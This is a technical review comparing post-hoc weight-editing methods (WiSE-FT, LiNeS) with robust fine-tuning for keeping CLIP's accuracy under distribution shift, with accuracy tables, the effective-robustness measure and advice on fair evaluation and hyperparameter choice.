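# Out-of-distribution generalisation of fine-tuned models: post-hoc weight methods and robust fine-tuning compared

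## What out-of-distribution generalisation means for a fine-tuned model

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a model's ability to stay accurate on data unlike the data it learned from. A fine-tuned model learns first from a large and varied collection of data (pre-training) and then from a smaller set of examples for one task (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning usually raises accuracy on new examples similar to those in the smaller set, but often lowers it on examples that look different.

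In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, the strongest of a family of image classifiers from OpenAI, on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy on ImageNet's own test photographs rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but average accuracy on five other test sets, which show ImageNet's kinds of object in other kinds of picture, fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. The first measure is the reference accuracy and the second is the shifted accuracy; many papers call them in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

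Later work finds the same pattern. *Lipsum-FT* (2024) reports that higher learning rates and more training steps each raise reference accuracy and lower shifted accuracy. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, still start from the observation that fine-tuning CLIP often lowers shifted accuracy.

### How CLIP classifies, and what tuning changes

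CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. The training objective rewarded similarity between the numbers for an image and those for its own caption, and penalised similarity with the other captions in the same batch.

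A model trained this way can classify images without any examples of the task. To sort photographs into ImageNet's classes, a user writes one caption per class ("a photo of a lemon"), runs the captions through the text network, and gives each photograph the class whose caption's numbers are most similar to the photograph's. The accuracy of this method is called zero-shot accuracy. On ImageNet, zero-shot CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on all 1.28 million labelled photographs.

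In symbols, if g(x) is the list of numbers for image x and W is a matrix with one column per class caption, the class scores are g(x)ᵀW. This has the form of an ordinary classifier with W as its last layer, so fine-tuning can begin from the zero-shot model. The image network below W is itself a stack of layers, each with adjustable numbers called weights. Shallow layers lie near the input image and deep layers near the answer. A tuning run can adjust W alone or the weights of every layer, and Wortsman and colleagues did both:

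| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet (reference) | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Average of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned, last layer only | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| Fine-tuned, all layers | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |

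The average combines one gain with four losses. With all layers tuned, accuracy rose by 6.3 points on ImageNet-V2, whose makers repeated ImageNet's collection procedure. It fell by 3.0 points on sketches, 5.8 on ObjectNet's objects in varied scenes, 9.2 on the paintings and sculptures of ImageNet-R, and 12.3 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Radford and colleagues had already seen this split when they fitted only a new last layer. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet and also rose on ImageNet-V2, but the average over seven shifted sets fell slightly. They took this as a sign that the gains from tuning are limited to data close to the ImageNet distribution.

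The middle row of the table shows that tuning the last layer alone gained 8.6 of the 9.6 points available on ImageNet and lowered accuracy on the shifted sets by 0.8 points. Tuning the other layers as well added one more point on ImageNet but lowered accuracy on the shifted sets by four points.

Full tuning also changes the network's internal representations a great deal. Morelli and colleagues compared CLIP's image representations before and after tuning using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of representations differ only by rotation and scale. They measured 0.40. It is less clear why such changes hurt performance on shifted images in particular. One theory is that tuning changes the features of reference images more than those of shifted images. *Lipsum-FT* tested this on CLIP and found no greater distortion on reference data. On DomainNet, a benchmark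 that mixes photographs with drawings and paintings, the features of the shifted images changed more.

### Three situations under one name

Papers use "out of distribution" for at least three different situations, so their results are hard to compare without knowing which one each paper tested.

The five sets in the table keep the labels and change the images. *Anchor-based Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language Models* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2024) formally defines this kind of shift as one where the distribution of images differs, P(X_ref) ≠ P(X_shift), while the relation between image and label stays fixed, P(Y|X_ref) = P(Y|X_shift). Its example is a model trained on photographs of cats and then given sketches of cats. An ideal classifier would be equally accurate on both. People seem to come close to this on at least one of the five sets, since *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution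 Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which human accuracy was similar on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2.

The labels also stay the same when the place or time changes, as with satellite images of regions absent from the tuning data or wildlife photographs from new sites. The style of the pictures may hardly change, but the backgrounds, lighting and frequency of each label do. Wortsman and colleagues tested CLIP on two such sets from the WILDS benchmark collection, and the pre-trained model scored under 30% on both, much lower than the 73.4% given above. The pre-trained model has so little skill to preserve that most of what the final model can do at the new site has to come from the tuning data.

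In the remaining case, the labels are new. Han and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned from cats and is then shown horses, so the old and new classes do not overlap. *Overcoming the Pitfalls of Vision-Language Model Finetuning for OOD Generalization* (2024) uses "OOD" in this sense, and finds that long tuning without regularisation lowers accuracy on classes absent from the tuning data, a loss usually called catastrophic forgetting.

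*LiNeS* (Wang, Favero and colleagues, 2024) measured forgetting over whole tasks. A smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, was tuned separately on each of eight image-classification tasks, and each tuned model was tested on its own task and on the other seven, the control tasks. Tuning raised average accuracy on the tuned task from 48.3% to 90.5% but lowered it on the control tasks from 48.3% to 38.0%.

A method can do well in one of these situations and badly in another, because the unchanged pre-trained model does well in some and badly in others. On control tasks, the tuning data teach nothing useful, and the pre-trained weights would score perfectly for retention. At a new wildlife site, the same weights are close to the worst option. Sketches of familiar classes are an intermediate case. The tuning data teach the labels, so a tuned model can in principle beat the pre-trained one, but the tuning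 photographs hold little information about drawings. A high score on control tasks is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well at new sites, and vice versa.

Measurements support this reasoning. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, covering both synthetic and natural shifts. Synthetic shifts modify existing images with noise, blur, artificial fog or adversarial perturbations, while natural shifts use unmodified images from other sources. Robustness to synthetic shifts often gave little or no robustness to natural ones. Conversely, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that zero-shot CLIP is more robust than standard models on natural shifts but generally no better on the other kinds in its benchmark. Han and colleagues criticise earlier robust tuning methods for focusing on changed images and neglecting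 new classes.

### Effective robustness

Accuracy on shifted data is an imperfect measure of robustness by itself, because models that do better on the reference data tend to do better on shifted data too. Taori and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one model scores 80% on the reference set and 75% on the shifted set, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with five for the first.

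Their solution was to subtract what one would expect. They plotted 78 standard models, all trained on ImageNet without any special robustness technique, and found that ImageNet accuracy predicted ImageNet-V2 accuracy almost perfectly. The fitted trend gives an expected shifted accuracy B(x) for any reference accuracy x (they write it β), and effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond it:

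effective robustness = shifted accuracy − B(reference accuracy)

The trend is linear only on a logit scale. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) write it as logit(B(x)) = w·logit(x) + c. The term logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) is the log-odds of a correct answer, and w and c come from a regression on the standard models.

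Suppose, using invented numbers, that the regression gives w = 1 and c = −0.9, and that a pre-trained model has 75% reference accuracy and 72% shifted accuracy. The logit of 75% is 1.10. Subtracting 0.9 leaves 0.20, which corresponds to an expected shifted accuracy of 55%, so the model's effective robustness is 72 − 55 = 17 points. Tuning then raises its reference accuracy to 85% and lowers its shifted accuracy to 70%. The trend predicts 70% shifted accuracy at 85% reference accuracy, so effective robustness drops to zero, although shifted accuracy fell by only two points. If a gentler tuning method instead gives 85% reference accuracy and 74% shifted accuracy, the resulting model has only four points of effective robustness, far fewer than the pre-trained model, but it is the most accurate of the three on shifted images.

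So effective robustness can fall while the model improves on everything a user cares about. It can also rise while the model gets worse, as Taori and colleagues found. Networks trained to withstand adversarial perturbations averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test of small changes between video frames, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the models they derived from. Taori and colleagues therefore also use relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a technique produces, and say a useful technique should improve both.

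Calculating the measure also requires a trend to subtract. On ImageNet-A, models weaker than a ResNet-50 score near chance and stronger ones improve steeply, so Taori and colleagues fitted two line segments instead of one.

Zero-shot CLIP was surprisingly robust by this measure. Most of the techniques in the 2020 testbed provided no effective robustness to natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which gained the better models about one or two points on ImageNet-V2. Radford and colleagues then reported that zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between reference and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. This advantage almost vanished when they fitted a new last layer on the full ImageNet training set. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), which compares several network architectures, also reports that fine-tuning on ImageNet lowers robustness, but a significant part remains.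 The amount that remains probably depends on the model and the tuning recipe.

### Out of distribution for which data?

A sketch of a lemon is unlike anything in a fine-tuning set of photographs, but it may resemble images in CLIP's pre-training data, which came from all over the internet. Wortsman and colleagues avoid the terms "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" because the zero-shot model never trained on ImageNet, so ImageNet is not "in" its distribution either. Their terms, "reference" and "shifted", describe only how a test set relates to the fine-tuning data.

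Copies of test images in CLIP's training data had little effect on its measured accuracy. Radford and colleagues searched that data for near-duplicates of images from 35 test datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. They acknowledge that their detector may have missed some copies among the 400 million training images.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, distinguish copies of test images in the training data (sample contamination) from other training images in the same style (domain contamination). They trained a classifier to tell natural photographs from renditions such as drawings and paintings, and applied it to LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. In a de-duplicated version with 200 million images, at least 7.9% (about 16 million)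 were renditions. They then trained one CLIP model from scratch on 57 million natural photographs and another on a random sample of the same size. On cleaned test sets of natural photographs, the models scored 39.7% and 37.0% respectively. On renditions, the model trained only on photographs scored 17.8% and the other 39.6%. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with renditions raised the first model's score on renditions to 40.8%.

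These models are small by CLIP's standards, and they were trained on LAION rather than the dataset OpenAI used. But the loss stayed proportionally about the same as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so it is hard to dismiss as an effect of small scale. It also fits the earlier finding in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) that language supervision does not explain CLIP's robustness. Models trained on the same images follow roughly the same trend whether they are trained with captions or plain labels.

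Handwritten digits are the opposite case. Radford and colleagues found almost no images resembling MNIST, a standard set of these digits, in CLIP's pre-training data. Zero-shot CLIP scored 88% on MNIST, less than logistic regression on raw pixels.

This changes how to interpret the fall from 73.4% to 68.6%. Much of what CLIP loses on sketches and paintings during fine-tuning is probably skill it had learned from such images. The first situation, familiar labels in changed images, is therefore closer to forgetting than the formal definitions suggest. For a model whose pre-training data included no drawings, the same test would measure something much closer to extrapolation.

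Effective robustness is ambiguous in the same way, because it too depends on which data count as the reference. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the reference test was drawn from YFCC. They then fitted a trend that uses accuracy on both training distributions at once, and most of the differences disappeared. In a parallel comparison, CLIP models trained on LAION had an average effective robustness of 5.96 points against ImageNet alone and 0.00 against both references.

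This weakens claims that one kind of pre-training is inherently more robust than another. It affects comparisons between tuned versions of one pre-trained model less, because they share the same pre-training data. Even there, Shi and colleagues could not say what the "training distribution" is for a model whose weights have been edited after training, and they drew no firm conclusion about such models.

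### The task vector and two kinds of remedy

Let θ₀ be the weights of the pre-trained model and θ₁ the weights after fine-tuning. The task vector, τ = θ₁ − θ₀, contains the change in each weight. The model's gains on the reference data and its losses elsewhere all come from τ.

Robust fine-tuning changes the training run to produce a different τ. For instance, Morelli and colleagues penalise certain changes in the network's image representations, while Han and colleagues supplement the bare class names with fuller captions. Post-hoc weight methods instead edit τ after training. WiSE-FT, from Wortsman and colleagues, multiplies the whole task vector by a mixing coefficient α between 0 and 1 and uses the weights θ₀ + ατ. LiNeS, from Wang and colleagues, multiplies each layer's part of τ by its own factor, smaller for shallow layers and larger for deep ones. A model soup averages the weights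 of several models tuned from the same θ₀, which amounts to averaging their task vectors. Researchers do not use the two category names consistently. The WiSE-FT paper has "robust fine-tuning" in its title, although its method edits finished weights.

Robust fine-tuning requires the tuning data and a new training run. A post-hoc edit requires the original and tuned weights, θ₀ and θ₁, and some data for choosing settings such as α. It takes very little computation, orders of magnitude less than robust fine-tuning according to Wang and colleagues. Someone who downloads a tuned model can therefore still edit it, as long as θ₀ is available. The two approaches can be combined, because robust fine-tuning also produces a θ₁, and so a task vector to edit.

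## Choosing the shifted test sets and the data allowed for tuning

Fine-tuning changes accuracy by very different amounts on different shifted sets, so the choice of test sets can determine the result of a comparison in advance. When Wortsman and colleagues tuned every layer of CLIP, accuracy fell by 12.3 points on ImageNet-A, while the score on photographs from new wildlife sites rose by 24.4 points.

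### The five ImageNet sets

Wortsman and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use the same five sets, all labelled with ImageNet's classes.

| Set | How its images differ from ImageNet's | ImageNet classes covered |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, from a repeat of ImageNet's collection procedure | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions, such as paintings and sculptures | 200 |
| ImageNet Sketch | Sketches in place of photographs | 1,000 |
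| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes | 113 |
| ImageNet-A | Unmodified photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 200 |

ImageNet-V2 is the mildest of these and mainly tests whether gains on ImageNet carry over to a fresh sample. ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch test a change of style, and ObjectNet tests a change of setting. ImageNet-A is harder to interpret because it consists of photographs selected because one network misclassified them. They have their difficulty for that network in common more than any visible property.

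Class counts matter when comparing scores. Pre-trained CLIP scores 89.0% on ImageNet-R and 76.6% on ImageNet, but ImageNet-R covers only a fifth of the classes, so the higher score does not show that paintings are easier to recognise than photographs. Comparing two models on the same test set is more informative.

CLIP's pre-training data weaken some of these tests more than others. Exact copies of test images in the data have little effect, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in their rendition experiment that familiarity with a style matters a good deal. ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch are therefore poor tests of whether CLIP can cope with an unfamiliar kind of picture.

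Two tuning methods that start from the same θ₀ share this familiarity, but it may still bias a comparison between them. Moving the weights back towards θ₀ recovers skill that θ₀ already had. For a style that was rare in the pre-training data, there would be much less skill to recover, so post-hoc methods that do well on these two sets may not do well on that style. The rendition experiment does not bear directly on ObjectNet or ImageNet-A, which consist of photographs.

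### New places: the WILDS sets

Two sets from the WILDS collection cover cases where the pre-trained model has little skill to preserve. FMoW is a satellite-image task whose shifted test images come from different regions and times than the tuning data. iWildCam is a wildlife-recognition task whose shifted test photographs come from new locations.

| CLIP score (%) | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned, all layers |
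|---|---|---|
| FMoW, reference accuracy | 28.0 | 73.3 |
| FMoW, shifted accuracy in the worst region | 23.8 | 46.0 |
| iWildCam, reference macro F1 | 15.1 | 52.1 |
| iWildCam, shifted macro F1 | 15.5 | 39.9 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a model's "zebra" predictions that are right) and recall (the share of actual zebras it finds). Macro F1 averages F1 over classes with equal weight, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

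The pre-trained model does about equally badly at old and new wildlife sites. Tuning opens a 12.2-point gap between them but also more than doubles the score at new sites, so judging the model by the gap alone would make tuning look harmful. Part of the 27-point gap on FMoW comes from comparing the average over all reference images (73.3%) with the score for the worst region (46.0%).

These metrics should not be averaged with ordinary accuracy on the ImageNet sets. They are useful for detecting methods that do well on sketches only by undoing the fine-tuning.

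### Generated shifts of known severity

Test sets of real photographs tend to differ from the training data in several ways at once. A photograph taken in snow may also be smaller or noisier than the training photographs, and any of these differences could cause a fall in accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses test images generated with Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from text, to control the shift.

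They first adjusted the generator's text inputs so that its ordinary pictures looked more like ImageNet's, which raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the pictures from 68% to 74%. Then, for every class and every shift, they trained a small set of extra weights that moves, for example, a picture of a dog towards a picture of a dog in heavy snow. The generator runs with weights θ + s·θ_LoRA, where θ_LoRA is the extra weights and the scale s sets the strength of the shift. They left the extra weights switched off for the first quarter of the generation steps, which fix the layout of the picture, so the object mostly keeps its shape as the snow gets heavier. The published set covers 100 ImageNet classes, with eight styles (such as cartoon and tattoo) and six kinds of weather, each at five severities. It has 192,168 images, including the unshifted versions.

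A strong shift can erase the object from an image, and such an image would count unfairly against every classifier. Dünkel and colleagues computed four similarity scores per image, two against captions and two against the unshifted version, and discarded an image if two of the four flagged it. On images labelled by hand, this filter removed 88% of those that no longer showed their class, along with 12% of the good ones. A filter based only on CLIP's match between image and caption removed 90% of the bad images but also 36% of the good ones. Most of these good images were hard cases, so removing them made classifiers look more robust than they were.

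Severity affected which model did best. Under the painting style, a standard vision transformer beat the other architectures at low severity but did worse than them at high severity. Failures under the cartoon style clustered around one scale, perhaps because classifiers switched to ImageNet's "comic book" class. A benchmark with only one severity level per style would not have shown either pattern.

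*CNS-Bench* has some limitations for someone tuning CLIP. Its main comparisons are between architectures and pre-training methods, not between ways of tuning one model. Its filter also partly uses CLIP, so it is more likely to remove images that CLIP fails to recognise, which could favour CLIP-based classifiers. And a ResNet-50 did better on the generated weather images than on real weather photographs from another benchmark, OOD-CV. Dünkel and colleagues attribute this to other differences in the real photographs, such as image quality, but generated fog may also be easier than real fog. The set seems most useful as a supplement, for finding the severity at which a model starts to fail.

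### Baselines, seeds and plots

Researchers should fix the list of shifted test sets before any results come in. On each set, they should also run two baselines, the pre-trained model and an ordinarily fine-tuned one, with the same code, captions and class names as the method under test.

Small evaluation choices change the measured accuracy. ObjectNet comes with its own class names, and using them in place of ImageNet's raises zero-shot CLIP's accuracy by 2.3 points. Wortsman and colleagues average 80 caption templates per class on most sets but wrote special captions for FMoW and iWildCam. For a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, they report zero-shot ObjectNet accuracy of 53.0% in the full-tuning experiment and 53.8% in the last-layer experiment, although the pre-trained model is the same. A baseline copied from another paper could easily be off by as much as a method's claimed gain.

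The two baselines also define a minimum standard. Suppose a user flips a coin for every image and runs either the pre-trained or the tuned model. Expected accuracy is then halfway between the two models on every test. For ViT-B/16, the pre-trained model scores 68.3% on ImageNet and 58.1% on average under shift, and the fully tuned model scores 81.3% and 53.8%. Coin-flipping gives 74.8% and about 56.0%. Other coin biases trace out the straight line between the two baselines. A method has achieved something only if its point lies above that line. (The line is straight on ordinary axes and bends on the logit axes used for effective robustness.)

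Training runs also differ by chance, for instance in the order of the examples. Wortsman and colleagues' error bars are 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals, which reflect only the finite number of test images, not the variation between random seeds. At 75% accuracy on 10,000 images, such an interval is about 0.85 points either side. Tuning several times with different seeds and plotting each run as a separate point would show the variation between runs. A post-hoc method should edit the weights from each run, so that its gain can be compared with this variation.

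Each point has reference accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical axis, with one plot per shifted set. Averages should come afterwards, because they can hide large changes on individual sets. ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP with different pre-training data, averaged 74.6% on the five shifted sets before full tuning and 75.0% after it, but its accuracy rose by 10.0 points on ImageNet-V2 and fell by 6.2 on ObjectNet and 3.6 on ImageNet-R.

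### Why reference accuracy cannot choose the settings

Every method has settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Researchers usually try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out reference data.

Wortsman and colleagues showed that choosing hyperparameters by accuracy on the reference data can work badly. They tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet for 10 epochs (passes through the data) at learning rates of 3·10⁻⁵ and 3·10⁻⁶. The two models differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet, which is a weak basis for choosing between them, but by as much as 8 points under shift. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy can also favour the less robust model. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3·10⁻⁵ gained 5 points on ImageNet but lost 8 under shift.

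The same thing happens with a post-hoc setting. On ViT-B/16, WiSE-FT's ImageNet accuracy peaks at 82.6% when the mixing coefficient α is between 0.65 and 0.75. Average accuracy on the shifted test sets is between 59.8% and 61.4% in that range, but reaches 63.5% at α = 0.40.

If a tester picks the setting that scores best on the shifted test sets, its score no longer estimates how the model would do on a new shift, partly because the best score may be due to luck. Suppose a tester measures 20 settings, all with a true accuracy of 75%, each on a separate sample of 10,000 images. The standard error of each measurement is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 10,000), or 0.43 percentage points, and the best of the 20 scores will be about 0.8 points too high on average. In practice, all settings are tested on the same images and make many of the same mistakes, so the excess is smaller.

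The more serious problem is that choosing a learning rate on labelled sketches requires data that most users of a robust model don't have, since they want protection against changes they haven't yet seen. An unrestricted search on the test sets also gives a larger advantage to methods with more settings, even if they are no better. WiSE-FT has one setting, LiNeS has two, and a combination of them has three.

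### Rules that keep the test sets out of the choice

The simplest rule is to use a fixed default. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. On ViT-B/16 this gives an average accuracy of 63.0% under shift, within half a point of the best. They based the recommendation on results from these same test sets, so it is a cleaner choice for other data. A default can also fit a new model poorly. BASIC-L, a more accurate model of the same general kind as CLIP, averages 84.1% under shift before tuning, 83.4% at α = 0.5, and 85.0% at α between 0.10 and 0.20. For an image model pre-trained on labelled photographs (JFT-300M), the default lowers ImageNet accuracy by 2.5 points compared with ordinary tuning. Wang and colleagues also used a fixed setting, a = b = 0.5, when they tested LiNeS on the five ImageNet sets. This setting halves the update to the first layer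 and keeps the full update to the last.

Another option is to set aside one shifted set for choosing and report results only on the others. How well this works depends heavily on which set it is, as the published ViT-B/16 accuracies make it possible to calculate:

| Set used to choose α | α chosen | Average on the other four sets (%) | The same four sets at α = 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.70 | 57.5 | 60.5 |
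| ImageNet Sketch | 0.40 | 65.8 | 65.3 |

Each row averages over different test sets, so results can be compared only within a row. ImageNet-V2 is so close to ImageNet that it favours nearly the same α as the reference data, and choosing α on it is three points worse than keeping the default. Choosing on ImageNet Sketch does slightly better than the default but loses 1.2 points on ImageNet itself. A validation shift has to be about as severe as the shifts it stands in for, which is hard to ensure when those shifts aren't known in advance.

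Generated images might help with choosing settings, since a tester can produce them without touching the real test sets. There is some evidence that they carry relevant information. Dünkel and colleagues report that fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on their generated images raised its performance on ImageNet-R by more than 10%. Choosing settings on generated pencil sketches and then testing on ImageNet Sketch would therefore expose much of the tested shift during tuning. Images with generated weather would make a fairer validation set for that test.

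Wang and colleagues used a third rule in their forgetting experiments, where the aim was to keep accuracy on control tasks. They set a = γ and b = 1 − γ, so that a single number γ determines how strongly LiNeS shrinks the update in shallow layers. For each tuned model they chose the γ that maximises

w · M_target + M_control

on validation data. M_target is accuracy on the tuned task divided by the fine-tuned model's accuracy, M_control is accuracy on the control tasks divided by the pre-trained model's, and w states how much more the tuned task matters. Dividing in this way puts both terms on a scale where 100% means "nothing lost". They used w = 2. The choice of w made little difference:

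| Weight w on the tuned task | Tuned task, normalised validation accuracy (%) | Control tasks, normalised validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8 | 101.9 |
| 2 | 100.0 | 101.5 |
| 5 | 100.2 | 100.8 |

This rule is attractive because it makes the trade-off explicit and lets a user with other priorities change w. But the seven control tasks used to choose γ are also used for testing, with different images. The results therefore describe forgetting on tasks that the tester knew about and had labelled data for. A stricter version would choose γ on some control tasks and test on others. The rule also suits retention better than generalisation to new places, where staying close to the pre-trained weights helps little.

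The right rule depends on what data the user will have. If they will have labelled images from one new region, using a separate validation shift is legitimate and probably the best choice. If they won't have any such data, a default fixed in advance is the only one of the three rules that doesn't require guessing at the shift or collecting other tasks. Under any rule, competing methods should get the same tuning data and a similar number of tries.

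### The best setting for every column

Even a paper that reports its settings openly can leave a flattering impression. Wortsman and colleagues include rows labelled "optimal α", in which they choose the coefficient separately for each column, and they say so in the captions. For ViT-B/16 the effect looks like this, with one test set per row:

| Accuracy (%) | α = 0.40 | α = 0.50 | α = 0.70 | Best α chosen separately |
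|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.5 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.1 | 72.8 | 73.2 | 73.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 79.6 | 78.7 | 75.2 | 80.1 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 54.1 | 53.9 | 52.4 | 54.1 |
| ObjectNet | 57.7 | 57.3 | 55.0 | 57.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 53.8 | 52.2 | 47.4 | 54.6 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 63.5 | 63.0 | 60.6 | 63.5 |

No tested model scores both 82.6% on ImageNet and 63.5% under shift, although the right-hand column seems to describe one. The α that gives 63.5% under shift gives 80.5% on ImageNet. Among the models that score 82.6% on ImageNet, the highest shifted average is 61.4%, at α = 0.65. The gap is widest on ImageNet-A, where the separately chosen α gives 54.6% and α = 0.70 gives 47.4%.

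Averaging such figures inflates the result further. For the larger ViT-L/14@336px, one of the paper's tables gives an optimal shifted average of 77.4%, which a single α achieves. Another gives 77.6%, the mean of five accuracies that each have their own α. The difference is small here because WiSE-FT has only one setting and accuracy changes slowly near the best α. With more settings, or a more sensitive one, the difference could exceed the gain being measured. Reporting every test at one setting or plotting the whole curve avoids the problem.

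## Fine-tuning methods that protect robustness during training

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce the average cross-entropy on the tuning examples. The cross-entropy for one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. This loss does not include shifted data, so minimising it does not directly preserve accuracy on them. Robust fine-tuning adds a term to the loss or a rule to the training procedure, usually to keep the weights, image features or outputs near their pre-trained values. Which of these is worth preserving depends on how fine-tuning lowers accuracy on shifted data.

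### How a new classifier distorts good features

A pre-trained network without a text encoder is usually fine-tuned by adding a new last layer with random weights and training all layers together. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that this random layer sends misleading gradients to features that were already good.

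They prove it for a very small model. A matrix F, which comes from pre-training, turns the input x into features, and a classifier v turns the features into a prediction vᵀFx. The loss on one example is e², where e = vᵀFx − y is the error. Its gradient with respect to F is

2e · v xᵀ

The argument then goes in four steps:

1. The classifier v starts out random, so the error is large and the features move in a direction that depends on v, however good they were before.
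2. The factor xᵀ confines the change to directions that occur in the training inputs. For a direction u perpendicular to all of them, the features Fu stay exactly as they were.
3. The classifier trains at the same time and adapts to the changed features.
4. A shifted input lies partly outside the training directions, so part of its features are the old ones, and the classifier no longer fits them.

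A small invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂ and the pre-trained feature is perfect, F = (1, 1), so the ideal classifier is v = 1. All training inputs lie along the first axis. Training v alone brings it to 1, and the model is right everywhere. Training both v and F from v = 0 in tiny steps raises v² and F₁² by equal amounts, so F₁² − v² stays at 1. Training ends when vF₁ = 1, which gives v = 0.79 and F₁ = 1.27. The model is then right along the first axis, but F₂ is still 1, so it predicts 0.79 instead of 1 for the input (0, 1). If v starts at 2, the prediction for that input is 1.82.

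Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Their main theorem puts a lower bound on the error outside the training directions, and the bound holds at every moment of the run, so stopping early does not avoid it. It grows with

φ² = |(v₀ᵀv*)² − (v*ᵀv*)²|

which measures how badly the initial classifier v₀ matches the ideal one, v*. The bound also subtracts the error in the pre-trained features, so it guarantees less when those features are poor. The subtraction allows for the possibility that this error and the one from tuning cancel out, which Kumar and colleagues consider unlikely.

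The remedy is to make φ small before the features change. Linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT) first trains the classifier alone on frozen features, then trains all layers from there. The proof that LP-FT works covers only perfect features, for which the first stage already gives zero error, so the case for LP-FT rests on experiments. Kumar and colleagues used CLIP ViT-B/16 for ImageNet, and ResNet-50 networks with several kinds of pre-training for the other datasets.

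| Accuracy (%) | Reference, six datasets | Shifted, ten test sets | Four ImageNet shifts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers from a random classifier | 85.1 | 59.3 | 48.1 |
| Classifier only | 82.9 | 66.2 | 58.1 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 | about 60.5 |

LP-FT took no more computation than ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, because each of its two stages ran for half as many epochs. Ordinary fine-tuning reached only 61.3% accuracy on the shifted test data, even when Kumar and colleagues used that data to choose the stopping point and learning rate. Training the classifier alone reached 67.1%.

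The exceptions also fit the theory. Full tuning beat classifier-only training on ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1, two test sets collected in nearly the same way as the reference data. It also did better when starting from a weaker pre-trained network with worse features, scoring 71% on new subspecies of familiar animals, compared with 66% for classifier-only training.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. On that animal task, ordinary tuning moved the features of reference images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The theory predicts this order, but the gap is only 13%, and *Lipsum-FT* found the opposite order for CLIP on DomainNet. LP-FT moved both kinds of features about 20 times less than ordinary tuning, so it might help simply because it moves them less. However, Kumar and colleagues report that LP-FT also beat an explicit penalty on movement and a higher learning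 rate for the classifier, though only on this dataset.

### Starting the classifier from CLIP's captions

CLIP does not need a randomly initialised classifier, because its embeddings of the class captions already form a classifier. Kumar and colleagues suggest starting from these embeddings in their conclusion, and Wortsman and colleagues did so. This makes φ small from the first step and the separate probing stage optional. Scores from two papers give a rough idea of how much the starting classifier matters for ViT-B/16. The random-start row is from Kumar and colleagues, and Morelli and colleagues quote the other two.

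| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.7 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| All layers, random classifier | 81.7 | 71.5 | 52.4 | 40.5 | 27.8 |
| All layers, caption classifier | 81.3 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 49.1 | 44.5 |

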